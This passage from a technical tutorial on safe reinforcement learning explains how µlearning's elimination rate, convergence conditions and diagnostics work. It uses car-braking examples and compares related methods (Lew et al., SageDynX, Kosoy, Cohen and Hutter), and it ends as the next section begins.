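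The hardest case is an agent that is also learning about the car. Albrecht and Stone describe agents that build models of others and use those models to make decisions. A pedestrian who notices that the car brakes whenever someone steps off the kerb may start stepping off more often. The pedestrian then learns about the car from each test, so the designers would need candidate models of how the pedestrian learns.

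## Setting the elimination rate

Experiments usually reduce performance. For example, a car that brakes to test its brakes arrives later. Leaving wrong models in the feasible set also reduces performance, because the car has to keep satisfying their constraints. The elimination rate (er) determines how the learner balances these two effects.

### The active algorithm

At each decision, the active version of µlearning checks whether any jointly safe action would distinguish between the feasible models. If so, the learner must take such an action with probability er. The rest of the time, the base learner chooses freely among the jointly safe actions. Fulton and Platzer compare er to the rate that balances exploring and exploiting, but here the learner is "deciding whether to insist on choosing a good experiment".

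The paper formally defines er a little differently, as the probability that the feasible set shrinks when a safe distinguishing action exists. This can be higher than the probability of insisting, because the base learner may choose a distinguishing action on its own. If the learner insists with probability 0.2, and the base learner brakes on a quarter of the remaining steps, the set of brake models shrinks with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The probability of insisting is the more useful meaning of er, because it is the only one of the two that designers can set.

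Fulton and Platzer describe the active algorithm in prose and name its two extra inputs, which are er and a function that predicts the next state under each model. Neither version of their paper prints the algorithm itself. The following listing is a reconstruction, made by adding those inputs to the basic algorithm:

```
1   previous = current = start
2   action = none
3   while the task is unfinished:
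4       if action is not none:
5           M = models in M that can explain (previous, action, current)
6       if M is empty: switch to the fallback and stop
7       allowed = actions that every model in M permits in current
8       experiments = actions in allowed for which two models in M
                      predict different next states
9       if experiments is not empty and random() < er:
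10          action = best(experiments)
11      else:
12          action = choose(allowed)
13      previous = current
14      current, reward = environment(current, action)
15      update(previous, action, current, reward)
```

Line 6 adds the check for an empty set that the published listing lacks. In line 9, `random()` returns a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, so the condition on er holds with probability er. In line 10, `best` stands for whichever way of scoring experiments the designers prefer.

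Suppose the car is 25 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, with er = 0.2 and a true braking strength of 6 m/s². Line 7 allows coasting and braking. The three models make the same prediction for coasting, so line 8 lists only braking. One time in five, line 10 makes the car brake. Otherwise the base learner chooses between coasting and braking. Once the car has braked for a second, line 5 removes B = 4 and B = 8. Only B = 6 remains, so the list of experiments is empty from then on and er has no further effect.

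Both branches choose from the same jointly safe actions, so the safety theorem holds for every value of er. The rate only affects how soon the limits loosen and how much reward is lost as a result.

It also affects the base learner's training data. Line 15 passes on the reward from every action, including those the base learner did not choose. This does not harm Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best available action regardless of which action was taken. Some other methods, which estimate the value of the policy that generated the data, would treat the forced braking as part of normal driving and underestimate the value of the states where it happened.

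### The two extremes

With er = 0, line 10 never runs and the algorithm is the basic version of µlearning. If the base learner explores with ε = 0.1 and has two permitted actions, it brakes at random on 5 percent of its steps, so it would still test the brakes after about 20 steps on average. But if there were ten permitted actions and only one distinguished the models, the average wait would be 100 steps. Designers also often reduce ε during training, and if the car has settled into coasting by the time ε is small, it may keep all three models indefinitely.

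With er = 1, the learner experiments at every opportunity, which Fulton and Platzer call locally active experimentation. This finishes soonest, but the base learner has no influence on the car's actions as long as a safe experiment exists. Some of those experiments may be useless for the task, like the engine tests mentioned earlier.

A rate of 1 is also risky if line 8 overestimates what an experiment can show. Suppose the speed sensor can be wrong by up to 1.5 m/s at both ends of a one-second braking test, and the position sensor is equally rough. The models predict different states, so line 8 lists braking as an experiment, but the reading may not contradict any of them. The learner then brakes again. Unless an early reading happens to remove the wrong models, the car stops within a few seconds. Once it has stopped, there is nothing left to test, so the base learner may accelerate to 2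 m/s. Braking would then count as an experiment again, and the car would creep forward about a metre at a time.

With er = 0.2, the base learner would still make four out of five decisions and the car would make some progress, although it would keep braking for no reason. The proper fix is to have line 8 list an action only if at least two models predict non-overlapping ranges of readings. But a designer who isn't sure the noise bounds are right has a good reason to keep er below 1.

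### How far the comparison with epsilon-greedy goes

Both ε and er are probabilities of giving up some immediate reward for information. Over a long run they behave very differently.

Suppose the car has learned that coasting is better than braking on a clear road, and each second of braking delays it by 1.2 seconds. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it brakes at random on 5 percent of its steps and loses an average of 0.06 seconds per step. That comes to a minute after 1,000 steps and ten minutes after 10,000. The car keeps losing time because ε is fixed and the random choice does not depend on how much the car has learned.

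Under er, a learner with exact sensors needs at most k experiments to remove k wrong models. Two of the three brake models are wrong, so the car loses at most 2.4 seconds to experiments in total, however long it drives. Designers often reduce ε over time to limit losses from exploring, but this is unnecessary with er.

A few bad results do not prove that an action is worse, because a reward estimate is an average of results that vary. But a single exact reading that contradicts a model is enough to discard that model for good.

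Noise narrows the gap between the two. If an experiment removes a wrong model only half the time, the learner needs an average of up to 2k experiments, and the total has no fixed maximum. The gap also narrows when the system keeps changing. If the learner has to restore all three models every 100 steps, it may spend up to 2.4 seconds on experiments in each round, or 0.024 seconds per step. That is still less than the 0.06 seconds lost to ε in this example, but like that loss, it continues for as long as the car drives.

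### What a given rate costs

Fulton and Platzer do not say how large er should be. A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a rough answer. It uses two costs:

- c is the reward lost in one experiment, compared with the best jointly safe action.
- g is the reward lost at each step because wrong models are still restricting the car.

Suppose a safe experiment exists at every step until the wrong models are gone. The learner insists on one with probability er, so it waits an average of 1/er steps for each, counting the step of the experiment itself. Removing k wrong models one at a time takes at most k experiments and an average of k/er steps. The expected loss is therefore at most about

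kc + gk/er

For the car, k is 2 and c is 1.2 seconds of delay. Suppose the extra caution delays the car by a tenth of a second for each second of driving, perhaps because it has to leave longer gaps in traffic. Then g is 0.1.

| er | Average steps to remove both models | Delay from experiments | Delay from caution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 2.4 s | 4.0 s | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.4 s | 1.0 s | 3.4 s |
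| 0.5 | 4 | 2.4 s | 0.4 s | 2.8 s |
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 s | 0.2 s | 2.6 s |

The experiments add the same total time in every row. A low rate only postpones them, and the car loses time by driving cautiously in the meantime. So if c and g are constant and the task is long, the best rate is 1, even when each experiment takes a lot of time. The exact value matters little once the rate is moderately high. Raising er from 0.05 to 0.2 saves 3 seconds, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 saves only 0.2 seconds.

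These figures are upper limits for this car, because one second of braking with exact sensors removes both wrong models at once, which halves every number in the table. The extra caution may also end before the last wrong model is gone. For example, if the true B is 8, the extra caution decreases when the learner removes B = 4 and again when it removes B = 6.

Other complications increase the loss. If a safe experiment exists on only one step in ten, the average wait becomes ten times longer. The total rises to 4.4 seconds for er = 1 and to 12.4 seconds for er = 0.2, so rare opportunities are a further reason for a high rate. The car also doesn't benefit from looser limits immediately, because the base learner has never tried the newly permitted actions and must first learn when to use them. This delay is roughly the same at any rate.

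### When a lower rate is better

The formula applies only if the task lasts long enough for the experiments to save more time than they take. If the car is five seconds from its destination, never testing the brakes loses 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 seconds, while testing them at once loses 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 seconds. With er = 0.2, the expected loss is about 1.1 seconds, since the car will probably run the test but may run it too late to help. Testing at once saves time only if the car has more than 13 seconds left to drive.

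Under these assumptions, a rate between 0 and 1 is never the best choice for a task of known length. Such a rate amounts to choosing randomly among plans that test at the first step, at a later step, or never. Each step of delay makes a plan worse by g, so the best plan is either to test immediately or not to test at all. An average over all the plans cannot be better than the best one.

A low rate can also pay when ordinary driving will soon provide the same information. Suppose the car has to brake for a traffic light about once every 30 seconds, at random. Braking there costs nothing extra and identifies the right model. Let s be the chance of meeting a light at any given step, here 1/30. At each step the car loses g, then either meets a light or, if it does not, insists on a test with probability er. The expected total is

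(g + c(1 − s)·er) / (s + (1 − s)·er)

| er | Expected delay if g = 0.02 | Expected delay if g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 s | 3.00 s |
| 0.1 | 1.05 s | 1.66 s |
| 0.5 | 1.16 s | 1.32 s |
| 1 | 1.18 s | 1.26 s |

The car should wait for a light if the penalty for caution is small, and test the brakes straight away if it is large. The better choice changes when g/s, the expected penalty for waiting for a light, equals c, which happens here at g = 0.04.

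A single rate for every state handles such differences crudely. The designers could instead let er depend on the state. It might be close to 1 where the car has to slow down anyway or where the road behind is clear, and close to 0 on a busy motorway. The safety proof allows this because every experiment still has to be jointly safe.

Designers often will not know how long the task will last or when a free test will come along. One simple rule is to wait until the accumulated loss from caution equals the loss from an experiment, and then require the experiment. With c = 1.2, the car would wait 12 steps if g is 0.1 and 60 steps if g is 0.02. If the task ends or a light appears before then, the car has lost only through its caution, which is the least it could have lost. Otherwise, it has lost about twice as much as it would have by testing immediately. Its loss is therefore never much more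 than double that of a driver who knew the future. Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem, after the skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair.

This rule requires estimates of c and g, which may be hard to get before the car has driven with looser limits. Without them, a moderate fixed rate such as 0.5 is a reasonable choice. With g = 0.1, its cost is within about 10 percent of the best rate's cost in both tables above, but about 45 percent higher if a safe experiment exists on only one step in ten.

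### Exploring until the goal is within reach

Some methods for related problems have no elimination rate. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) separate exploring from exploiting completely and use a planning problem to decide when to switch. One of their examples is a free-flying space robot that grasps a payload of unknown mass and must carry it to a destination without hitting anything.

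The robot's model contains unknown parameters, and the data narrow these down to a set that contains the true values with high probability. The robot starts in a safe region where a simple controller can keep it whatever the parameters are. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Look for a plan that reaches the goal and is safe for every parameter value still in the set. If there is one, carry it out.
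2. Otherwise, find a plan that gathers information, is also safe for every remaining value and ends back in the safe region. Carry it out, update the set and return to step 1.

In terms of µlearning, er is 1 until the goal is reachable under all the feasible models, and 0 afterwards. If no useful exploration is possible, the robot can still stay in its safe region, so step 2 always has a solution. Lew and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the robot respects all its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the designers accept. If the goal eventually becomes reachable, the robot also reaches it. The safety guarantee holds even if obstacles completely surround the goal, in which case the robot explores forever.

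The switch suits a task that the robot cannot do safely at first. Suppose a car may cross a junction ahead of a lorry only if its brakes provide at least 6 m/s² of deceleration. The algorithm would first test the brakes on a clear stretch of road, and the car would then cross if the test showed they were strong enough.

It is less suitable when caution merely slows the task. If the car can reach its destination by obeying the rule for B = 4, step 1 succeeds immediately and the car never tests its brakes. On a trip of 1,000 seconds with g = 0.1, the car loses 100 seconds this way, compared with 1.3 seconds for an immediate test. Lew and colleagues acknowledge that separating the phases sacrifices some performance, but planning both together is computationally intractable. They do not estimate the loss.

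There is also no proof that exploration will make the goal reachable; the theorem assumes that it will. The plans in step 2 aim for states where the model is most uncertain, which Lew and colleagues find works well in practice.

### Learning only as much as the reward requires

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, replace that assumption with a proof and tie the decision to explore to the reward. Their algorithm, SageDynX, keeps a set of all the dynamics that are consistent with the data so far. It then compares two values:

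- The optimistic value is the most reward the machine could earn if the most favourable dynamics in the set were true. The policy only has to be safe under those dynamics, with a small margin.
- The pessimistic value is a reward that the machine is sure to be able to earn with a policy that is safe under all the dynamics in the set.

The true optimum lies below the optimistic value, so the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values limits how much the machine could gain by learning more. When this gap is small enough, the machine stops exploring and uses the pessimistic policy.

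Suppose a car following the rule for the weakest brakes is sure to finish a trip in 62 seconds, but could finish in 55 if B = 8. If the designers will accept a loss of 2 seconds, the car has to find out more about its brakes. In heavy traffic the best possible time might be 61 seconds, so the car would stop experimenting even though it still could not tell B = 4 from B = 8. A rule that aimed to identify the right model would keep testing.

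If the gap is too large, SageDynX looks for a policy that is safe under every remaining possibility and, under at least one of them, leads to a state where the predictions are still very uncertain. The machine may never reach that state, because its movements can't yet be predicted exactly. But Prajapat and colleagues prove that the attempt provides useful data either way. If the machine follows the predicted path, it reaches the uncertain state and takes a measurement there. If it strays far from the path, it must have passed through some state where the prediction was poor, and the measurement from that state is informative.

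After an informative measurement, the machine updates the set and plans again from where it is. Each plan must include a safe way back to a known safe region, but the machine normally need not use it until it has finished exploring. The algorithm of Lew and colleagues instead ends every exploratory trip in the safe region. For a car whose safe region is standing still, skipping the return would save a stop and a start after each experiment.

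The main theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The machine is safe throughout, it stops exploring after a bounded number of rounds, and the policy it ends up with earns nearly as much as the best safe policy. The designers can choose a smaller tolerance ε in exchange for longer exploration, but noise sets a lower limit. (This ε measures accuracy and is unrelated to the ε in epsilon-greedy.)

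The "best safe policy" must keep a margin of ε from the safety limits, and the machine must be able to reach it through continuous changes that pass only through safe policies. If two good ways of driving have only dangerous ways between them, a safe learner that starts with one may never discover the other. The guarantee covers rewards over a limited planning horizon, and the machine must already know its dynamics quite accurately inside the safe region.

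The theorem also doesn't cover the reward lost during experiments. In the earlier formula, this loss was kc, and SageDynX doesn't compare it with the gap before deciding to explore. On a five-second trip, it might run a test that loses more reward than it can recover. The rule works best for a machine that will use the final policy many times.

The bound on exploration time can be very large. For a common class of smooth dynamics, it grows as (1/ε²)·(log 1/ε)^(2n) samples, where n is the number of state variables. Prajapat and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than roughly (1/ε²)·(log 1/ε)^(n/2), and describe their exploration as close to optimal, but the gap between the two bounds can still be large. With four state variables and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in the upper bound, ignoring constants. Both bounds describe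 worst cases, and actual exploration may be much faster.

The stopping rule can cause unnecessary exploration. To ensure that the pessimistic value is attainable, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty that can grow exponentially with the planning horizon. The growth depends on a constant L that limits how quickly nearby states can move apart. If L is 1.2, L^20 is about 38, so even a small uncertainty can become a large penalty over 20 steps. The two values may then stay far apart even after the policy is good.

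In experiments, SageDynX did much better than a learner with fixed phases of exploring and exploiting. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on a drone with six state variables, which had to follow a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic effects, and on a racing car with four state variables. They compared it with a controller that learned nothing new and with a two-stage learner, which explored for the first 500 steps with the drone and the first 1,000 with the car before trying to follow the path. They measured how far each machine strayed from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics, and added this up over time. Averaged over ten random seeds, the total for SageDynX was about a tenth of that for either alternative on both tasks. Computing one sequence of commands for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card, fast enough for real-time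 use.

The two-stage learner was a weak baseline, however, because it explored for a fixed time and without regard to the task. A shorter first stage might have reduced its losses considerably. The comparison also left out the method of Lew and colleagues, which stops exploring as soon as the goal is within reach. The experiments still support the idea behind the calculation above, that a learner should gather only information that will loosen a limit relevant to its task.

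### What the cruise-control test shows about the rate

The main experimental evidence for µlearning is Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control simulation, described earlier, in which an unknown factor p multiplies the acceleration the software chooses. Each episode lasts at most 100 steps, and p stays constant throughout.

µlearning earned more reward than Justified Speculative Control and avoided its 204 crashes, about one for every five episodes. Justified Speculative Control has only one model. As Fulton and Platzer explain, when an observation contradicts that model, the learner gives up on efficiency and tries to get back to states that the model describes. In this test there was often nowhere to go back to. If p differed from the value in the model, the model was wrong wherever the car accelerated or braked, for the whole episode. This probably accounts for much of the difference in both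 crashes and reward.

Fulton and Platzer cite their experiments as evidence that active experimentation is effective on representative problems, but they do not give the value of er they used or compare different rates. A run with er = 0 would show how much the deliberate experiments contributed, but they do not report one. The advantage over Justified Speculative Control could come entirely from having the right value of p among the candidates and obeying all of them until the data ruled some out.

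Also, er probably makes little difference in this task. Suppose the candidates for p are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the software chooses an acceleration of 2 m/s². After one second, the relative speed will have changed by 1, 2 or 3 m/s, depending on p. With exact readings, any acceleration or braking identifies p, and a car can hardly follow another without accelerating or braking. The base learner would therefore identify p within the first few of its 100 steps without trying to, whatever the elimination rate.

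The rate should matter more on an open motorway, where a car can drive for a long time without braking. A useful test would run the same learner on such a road at several rates, including 0 and 1, and record how much reward it lost at each rate before eliminating the wrong models.

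## Checking that the model set is sure to shrink

The estimates of what a given elimination rate requires were based on the assumption that safe experiments remain available until the wrong models are gone. Fulton and Platzer prove that the feasible set shrinks to the accurate model alone under a condition of this kind. The condition is demanding, and even the car with unknown brakes does not meet it.

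### The convergence theorem

The theorem is about a single wrong model m. If every state offers an action that is safe under all the models and whose result would contradict m, then the probability that the learner has removed m approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. By a corollary, if every wrong model has such an action in every state, the feasible set converges to the accurate model with probability 1. Exceptions are conceivable, such as a learner that happens never to insist on an experiment, but together they have probability zero.

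The definitions behind the theorem and the meaning of a limit add further conditions. The full list is:

- The initial set is finite and includes the accurate model, and there are finitely many actions.
- The real system never changes, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Every state offers at least one jointly safe action.
- The model monitors never reject the accurate model.
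- Only one candidate is accurate.
- Every state offers, for each wrong model, a jointly safe action that distinguishes it from the accurate one.
- Whenever a safe distinguishing action exists, the set shrinks with probability er, whatever happened earlier, and er lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- The run never ends.

The upper limit on er is unnecessary. If er is 1 and the other conditions hold, the learner removes at least one wrong model at every step, so it removes all k wrong models in at most k steps.

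Designers can easily break the condition that only one candidate is accurate. Suppose they have one candidate for B = 6 and add another, as a precaution, that allows any braking strength from 3 to 9 m/s². If the real B is 6, the second candidate is also accurate by Fulton and Platzer's definition, because its plant allows everything the car does. No observation can remove it, so the car must always leave 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s, however many experiments it runs. Ranges should sit side by side, as in the earlier example of 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9, not one inside another.

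The condition must hold in every state, and it fails when the car is stopped. A moving car can always brake, and with exact sensors this distinguishes the three models. When the car is stationary, braking or staying still reveals nothing about the brakes, and accelerating only tests the engine. Testing the brakes therefore takes two steps, accelerating and then braking, but the theorem only covers one-step experiments.

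### The proof, with its sum corrected

The longer version of the paper includes a counting proof. It starts with k wrong models and treats each step as a coin toss that lands heads with probability er, where each head removes exactly one wrong model. A real step may remove several, so the real search is at least as fast. The search can be unfinished after n steps only if fewer than k of the n tosses landed heads.

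The probability of that is

Σ C(n, j)·er^j·(1 − er)^(n−j), for j from 0 to k − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n tosses are the heads. Fulton and Platzer print this sum without the factor C(n, j). Their version therefore counts only one possible order for each number of heads. With 60 steps and one head, for example, it includes the case where the head comes first and leaves out the other 59.

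The difference is large. The table gives the probability that the search is unfinished with four wrong models and er = 0.1.

| Steps | Sum as printed | Corrected sum |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.0% | 32.9% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| 97 | 0.004% | 1.0% |

A designer who relied on the printed sum to be 99 percent sure that the search was over would wait 45 steps. A third of the runs could still be unfinished then, and the correct wait is 97 steps.

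The theorem still holds after the correction. C(n, j) is at most n^j, and (1 − er)^n shrinks much faster than n^j grows, so the corrected sum also tends to zero. The average time is still at most k/(er) steps, or 40 in this example, as estimated earlier.

The same counting applies to the theorem's claim about a single model m. As long as m remains, a safe experiment is available in every state, so the set shrinks with probability er at each step. The learner can remove at most k − 1 other wrong models before it removes m.

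### An experiment that the learner gets only once

Fulton and Platzer give a small counterexample to show that requiring experiments is not enough by itself. A variable x must never fall below zero. The controller may set x to 0 or 1, but only at time zero, and x then changes at a rate F. There are three candidate models: F = 0, F = 5, and F = x, which makes x grow in proportion to its own size. After one second the models predict the following values of x.

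| Starting value | F = 0 | F = 5 | F = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.72 |

Both starting values are safe under all three models, since x never falls in any of them. Suppose the true rate is 0. If the learner starts with x = 1, it observes 1 and removes both wrong models. If it starts with x = 0, it observes 0 and removes only F = 5. From then on x stays at 0 under both of the remaining models, so nothing will ever separate them. (By the usual rules of the notation, the time limit as printed applies only to x = 1, so the controller could set x to 0 again later. This changes nothing, because both models would still predict 0.)

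Starting with x = 0 satisfies the definition of active experimentation, because the model set shrinks at the only step where it can, and the definition requires nothing at steps where no experiment exists. Even setting er = 1 does not help, because both starting values count as good experiments. A learner that picks between them at random gets stuck with two models half the time.

How the learner scores experiments matters more here than the rate. The earlier rule that minimises the number of models left in the worst case would pick x = 1, which always leaves one model, over x = 0, which may leave two. In a longer task, the learner would also have to look ahead to check which experiments an action makes impossible later.

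The leftover model does no harm in this example, because F = 0 and F = x predict the same future and permit the same actions when x is 0. A leftover model is a problem only if its controller monitor forbids an action that the accurate model permits.

### When a model forbids its own refutation

Suppose the car has stopped 1.4 m from a wall and needs to pull up closer. Its true braking deceleration B is 8 m/s², but the model set still includes B = 4, 6 and 8. Accelerating for one second would move the car 1 m and bring it to 2 m/s. It would then need 0.5 m to stop if B = 4, 0.33 m if B = 6 and 0.25 m if B = 8. The totals are 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25 m, so the car would hit the wall only if B = 4. The car may not move while that model remains in the set, but it can rule the model out only by moving and then braking.

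Raising the elimination rate has no effect, because no jointly safe action is an experiment. But if the car has a reverse gear and clear road behind it, it can back away and test its brakes there. The deadlock is permanent only if no jointly safe sequence of actions leads to an observation that contradicts the model.

Such models are easy to construct. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes one that matches the true model of the world until some event happens for the first time, then predicts zero reward forever. A version for the car might match the accurate model up to 15 m/s and predict an uncontrollable skid at any higher speed. Its controller monitor would forbid driving faster than 15 m/s, so the model's predictions about permitted driving would all be correct. The model is self-protecting because only an action it forbids could produce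 evidence against it.

Cohen and Hutter want their agent to be held back in this way. The agent groups the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. If β is close enough to 1, the self-protecting model is always in this group, so the agent expects no reward from causing the event and does not cause it. They prove that the agent never causes the event for the first time, with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the self-protecting model. If w is 0.001 and the designers accept a 1 percent chance of failure, β has to be at least 0.99999.

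This protects against dangers that nobody has listed, because the agent's set is rich enough to contain a self-protecting model for every event in a very broad class. A set that rich would stop µlearning from making progress. A designer who adds candidates for extra safety may well add one that no safe experiment can remove, and the limits then never loosen in that respect.

Weighting the models by probability does not resolve the deadlock. Until the event happens, the two models assign the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Driving a million kilometres at 14 m/s would provide no evidence about whether the car skids at 16 m/s.

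### Evidence from elsewhere, or an accepted risk

The easiest remedy is to refute the self-protecting model before the car sets off. If a driver has already taken the same car to 20 m/s without skidding, the designers can run the recording of that drive through every model monitor, and the self-protecting model will fail.

A recording is evidence only about the system that produced it. A recording made on new tyres and dry asphalt cannot refute a model of worn tyres in the rain. The recording must also contain the forbidden action, so somebody must already have taken the risk. Somebody probably has in a common car, but there may be no such recording for the first machine of its kind.

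Simulated tests may be safer than real ones, but they cannot refute a model of the real car, because a simulator's brakes are as strong as its programmer made them. If the programmer assumed B = 8, a simulated braking test will contradict B = 4 even if 4 is the real car's value. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, mentions spacecraft and surgery as cases where a simulation may not reflect every detail that matters. Simulation is still useful for finding deadlocks in advance.

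The designers could also delete the self-protecting model if they judge it too unlikely to worry about. Fulton and Platzer argue against leaving out unlikely disturbances, but their argument has less force against deleting a whole model. A disturbance could occur at any moment, so the risk of ignoring it grows as the car drives. Whether a model is correct for this car doesn't change during the run. Deleting a model with a probability of 0.1 percent therefore adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, however far the car drives. But in a fleet of 10,000 cars whose tyres differ independently, the deleted model would be correct for roughly ten.

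The weakness of this remedy is that the 0.1 percent has to come from judgement or outside evidence, because no amount of permitted driving changes the odds between the self-protecting model and the accurate one. The designers should add up the probabilities of all the models they delete, since twenty deletions at 0.1 percent each amount to 2 percent. They also give up the original safety theorem by using this remedy.

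### Asking an adviser

Kosoy's paper starts with a problem that no learner can solve alone. One of two actions earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, Kosoy's term for a state where the reward is zero forever. The learner does not know which action is which, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two possible worlds. If entering the trap counted as unsafe, µlearning could not begin, because neither action would be jointly safe.

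Kosoy's solution is to let the learner delegate a decision to an adviser, such as a human expert. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have a probability greater than some small ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. It does not otherwise have to perform well.

Each of the learner's hypotheses describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

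1. At the start of each interval of T steps, pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability. Plan to act as would be best if it were true.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities from the new state and, after a delegation, from the adviser's choice.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

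Step 2 closely resembles the filter for jointly safe actions, except that the safety rule comes from the adviser's expected behaviour instead of a proof. In the two-action problem, a single delegation is enough to decide between the hypotheses. The action the adviser takes cannot be the trap, so the choice refutes one hypothesis before the reward arrives.

The accepted risk in step 4 is discarding the true hypothesis. With N hypotheses, the probability of ever doing so is at most η(N − 1), and the average number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε). With four hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the risk is at most 3 percent and the bound on delegations is about 1,400 times an unstated constant. Reducing η to 0.001 lowers the bound on the risk to 0.3 percent but makes the bound on delegations ten times larger. These are worst cases, and the two-action problem shows that far fewer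 delegations can be enough.

Kosoy also proves that the total lost reward and the number of delegations both grow more slowly than the length of the task. If the planning horizon is 16 times longer, the bound on total lost reward is 8 times larger and the number of delegations roughly doubles. The result covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designers have to set η and T in advance for a particular horizon.

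Cohen and Hutter's agent has a mentor for a similar reason, since pessimism discourages it from exploring. At each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over if the worst-case value is zero. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Unlike Kosoy's bounds, these results hold for an infinite list of models, but they don't limit how long this takes. The agent also requires far too much computation to be practical except with very simple models.

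For µlearning, the designers could call an adviser, such as a test driver, whenever a feasible model forbids the only useful experiment. If the driver takes the car to 16 m/s without skidding, the usual elimination step removes the self-protecting model. The safety proof covers only actions that pass the filter, so the car's safety during that drive depends on the driver.

The remedy therefore depends on what the adviser knows. A driver who has tested these tyres on a skid pan can settle the question, but one who knows no more than the software must either refuse, which leaves the deadlock in place, or gamble. Cohen and Hutter also point out that a person asked to watch and intervene may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Letting the adviser drive is therefore safer than asking them to approve the software's plan.

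### A weaker condition that is enough

Designers can replace the requirement of an experiment in every state with a much weaker one, which is not in Fulton and Platzer's paper. The weaker requirement is that, for some fixed number of steps N and some fixed probability p greater than zero, whenever a wrong model remains, the learner has at least probability p of removing at least one wrong model within the next N steps, whatever has happened so far.

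To see that this is enough, divide the run into blocks of N steps. Each block that begins with a wrong model in the set removes at least one with probability at least p. The blocks now play the part of single steps in the corrected proof, with p in place of er. The learner needs at most k successful blocks, and these take at most k/p blocks on average, so

expected time ≤ kN/p steps

The probability that the search is unfinished after b blocks is at most the same binomial sum as before, with b in place of n and p in place of er. This sum tends to zero as b grows, so the set still converges to the accurate model with probability 1, as long as that model is never removed. The condition in the original theorem is the case N = 1 and p = er.

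Suppose that a delivery van with the three brake models and er = 0.2 sets off within ten steps with probability at least 0.9 whenever it is standing. Over the next ten steps, it requires a braking test at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If it stops before then, it must have braked, which also counts as a test. So it removes a model within 20 steps with probability at least 0.9 × 0.89, or about 0.8. With two wrong models, the expected time to remove both is at most 2 × 20/0.8 = 50 steps.

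The choice of N affects the bound. If the designers allowed only one step of driving after the van sets off, N would be 11 and p would be 0.18, and the bound would rise to 122 steps for the same van. They can try several values of N and keep the smallest bound. The count must exclude hours when the van is parked, because no experiment is possible then.

The condition also covers noisy tests. In the earlier example with a tolerance of 2.2 m/s, a single reading removed B = 6 only about a third of the time when the true value was 4. If the learner can run such a test at any step and insists on one with probability 0.2, then p is about 0.067, and removing both wrong models takes at most 30 steps on average. This assumes the errors in different readings are independent.

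A rate that falls over time can break the condition. Designers often reduce ε during training and might do the same with er. Suppose the learner insists with probability 1/t² at step t, starting at step 2. The probability that it never insists is one half. If the probability is 1/t instead, the learner is certain to insist eventually, but the average wait is infinite, because the probability of still waiting after step T is 1/T. Keeping the rate above a fixed positive minimum avoids both problems.

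The milder condition still fails in the two bad cases described earlier. In the counterexample, p is zero for every N once the learner starts with x = 0. It is also zero for every N when a car can never safely refute a self-protecting model.

### Checks for a stalled learner

Designers can find many of these problems before the car moves. For each pair of candidate models, they should look for a jointly safe sequence of actions on which the two make different predictions. If none exists, they should compare the two models' controller monitors. The pair is harmless if both monitors permit the same actions. If one monitor is stricter, its model may restrict the car permanently, and the designers need evidence from elsewhere or an adviser.

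They can then run the learner in simulation once for each candidate, with that candidate as the real system, and record which models remain at the end and how long each removal took. Repeating these runs many times gives an estimate of p for each candidate, and the smallest estimate is the one to use. The estimates depend on how realistic the simulated traffic and roads are.

While the car is running, the program should keep a second list alongside its list of experiments:

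`blocked = actions outside allowed for which two models in M predict different next states`

These are the tests that would be useful to the learner but that some feasible model forbids. The program should record which model forbids each one. You can usually tell from the two lists and the size of the feasible set why the set has stopped shrinking.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to do |
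|---|---|---|
| Experiments are available, but the learner never runs one | er is zero or very low | Raise er |
| The learner runs experiments, but no model fails | The noise is larger than the differences between predictions | Brake for longer, or compare readings that are further apart |
| There are no experiments, but there are blocked ones | A model forbids its own refutation | Look for a safe route to another test, then for recorded data or an adviser |
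| There are no experiments and no blocked ones | The models agree in this state | Move to another state, and ignore the difference if the models agree everywhere |

Designers can use an alarm to know when to check the log. If the estimate of p is right and a wrong model remains, the probability of b blocks in a row without a removal is at most (1 − p)^b. For the van, this bound falls below 1 percent after three blocks, so the alarm should go off after 60 steps in service without a removal if more than one model is left. For a car with a reliable experiment at every step and an er of 0.2, it should go off after 21 such steps.

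This alarm is much less urgent than the one for an empty feasible set. If the accurate model is still in the set, a stalled learner is as safe as it was at the start. The car can finish its trip under the strict limits while the engineers read the log.

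## Continuous families of models

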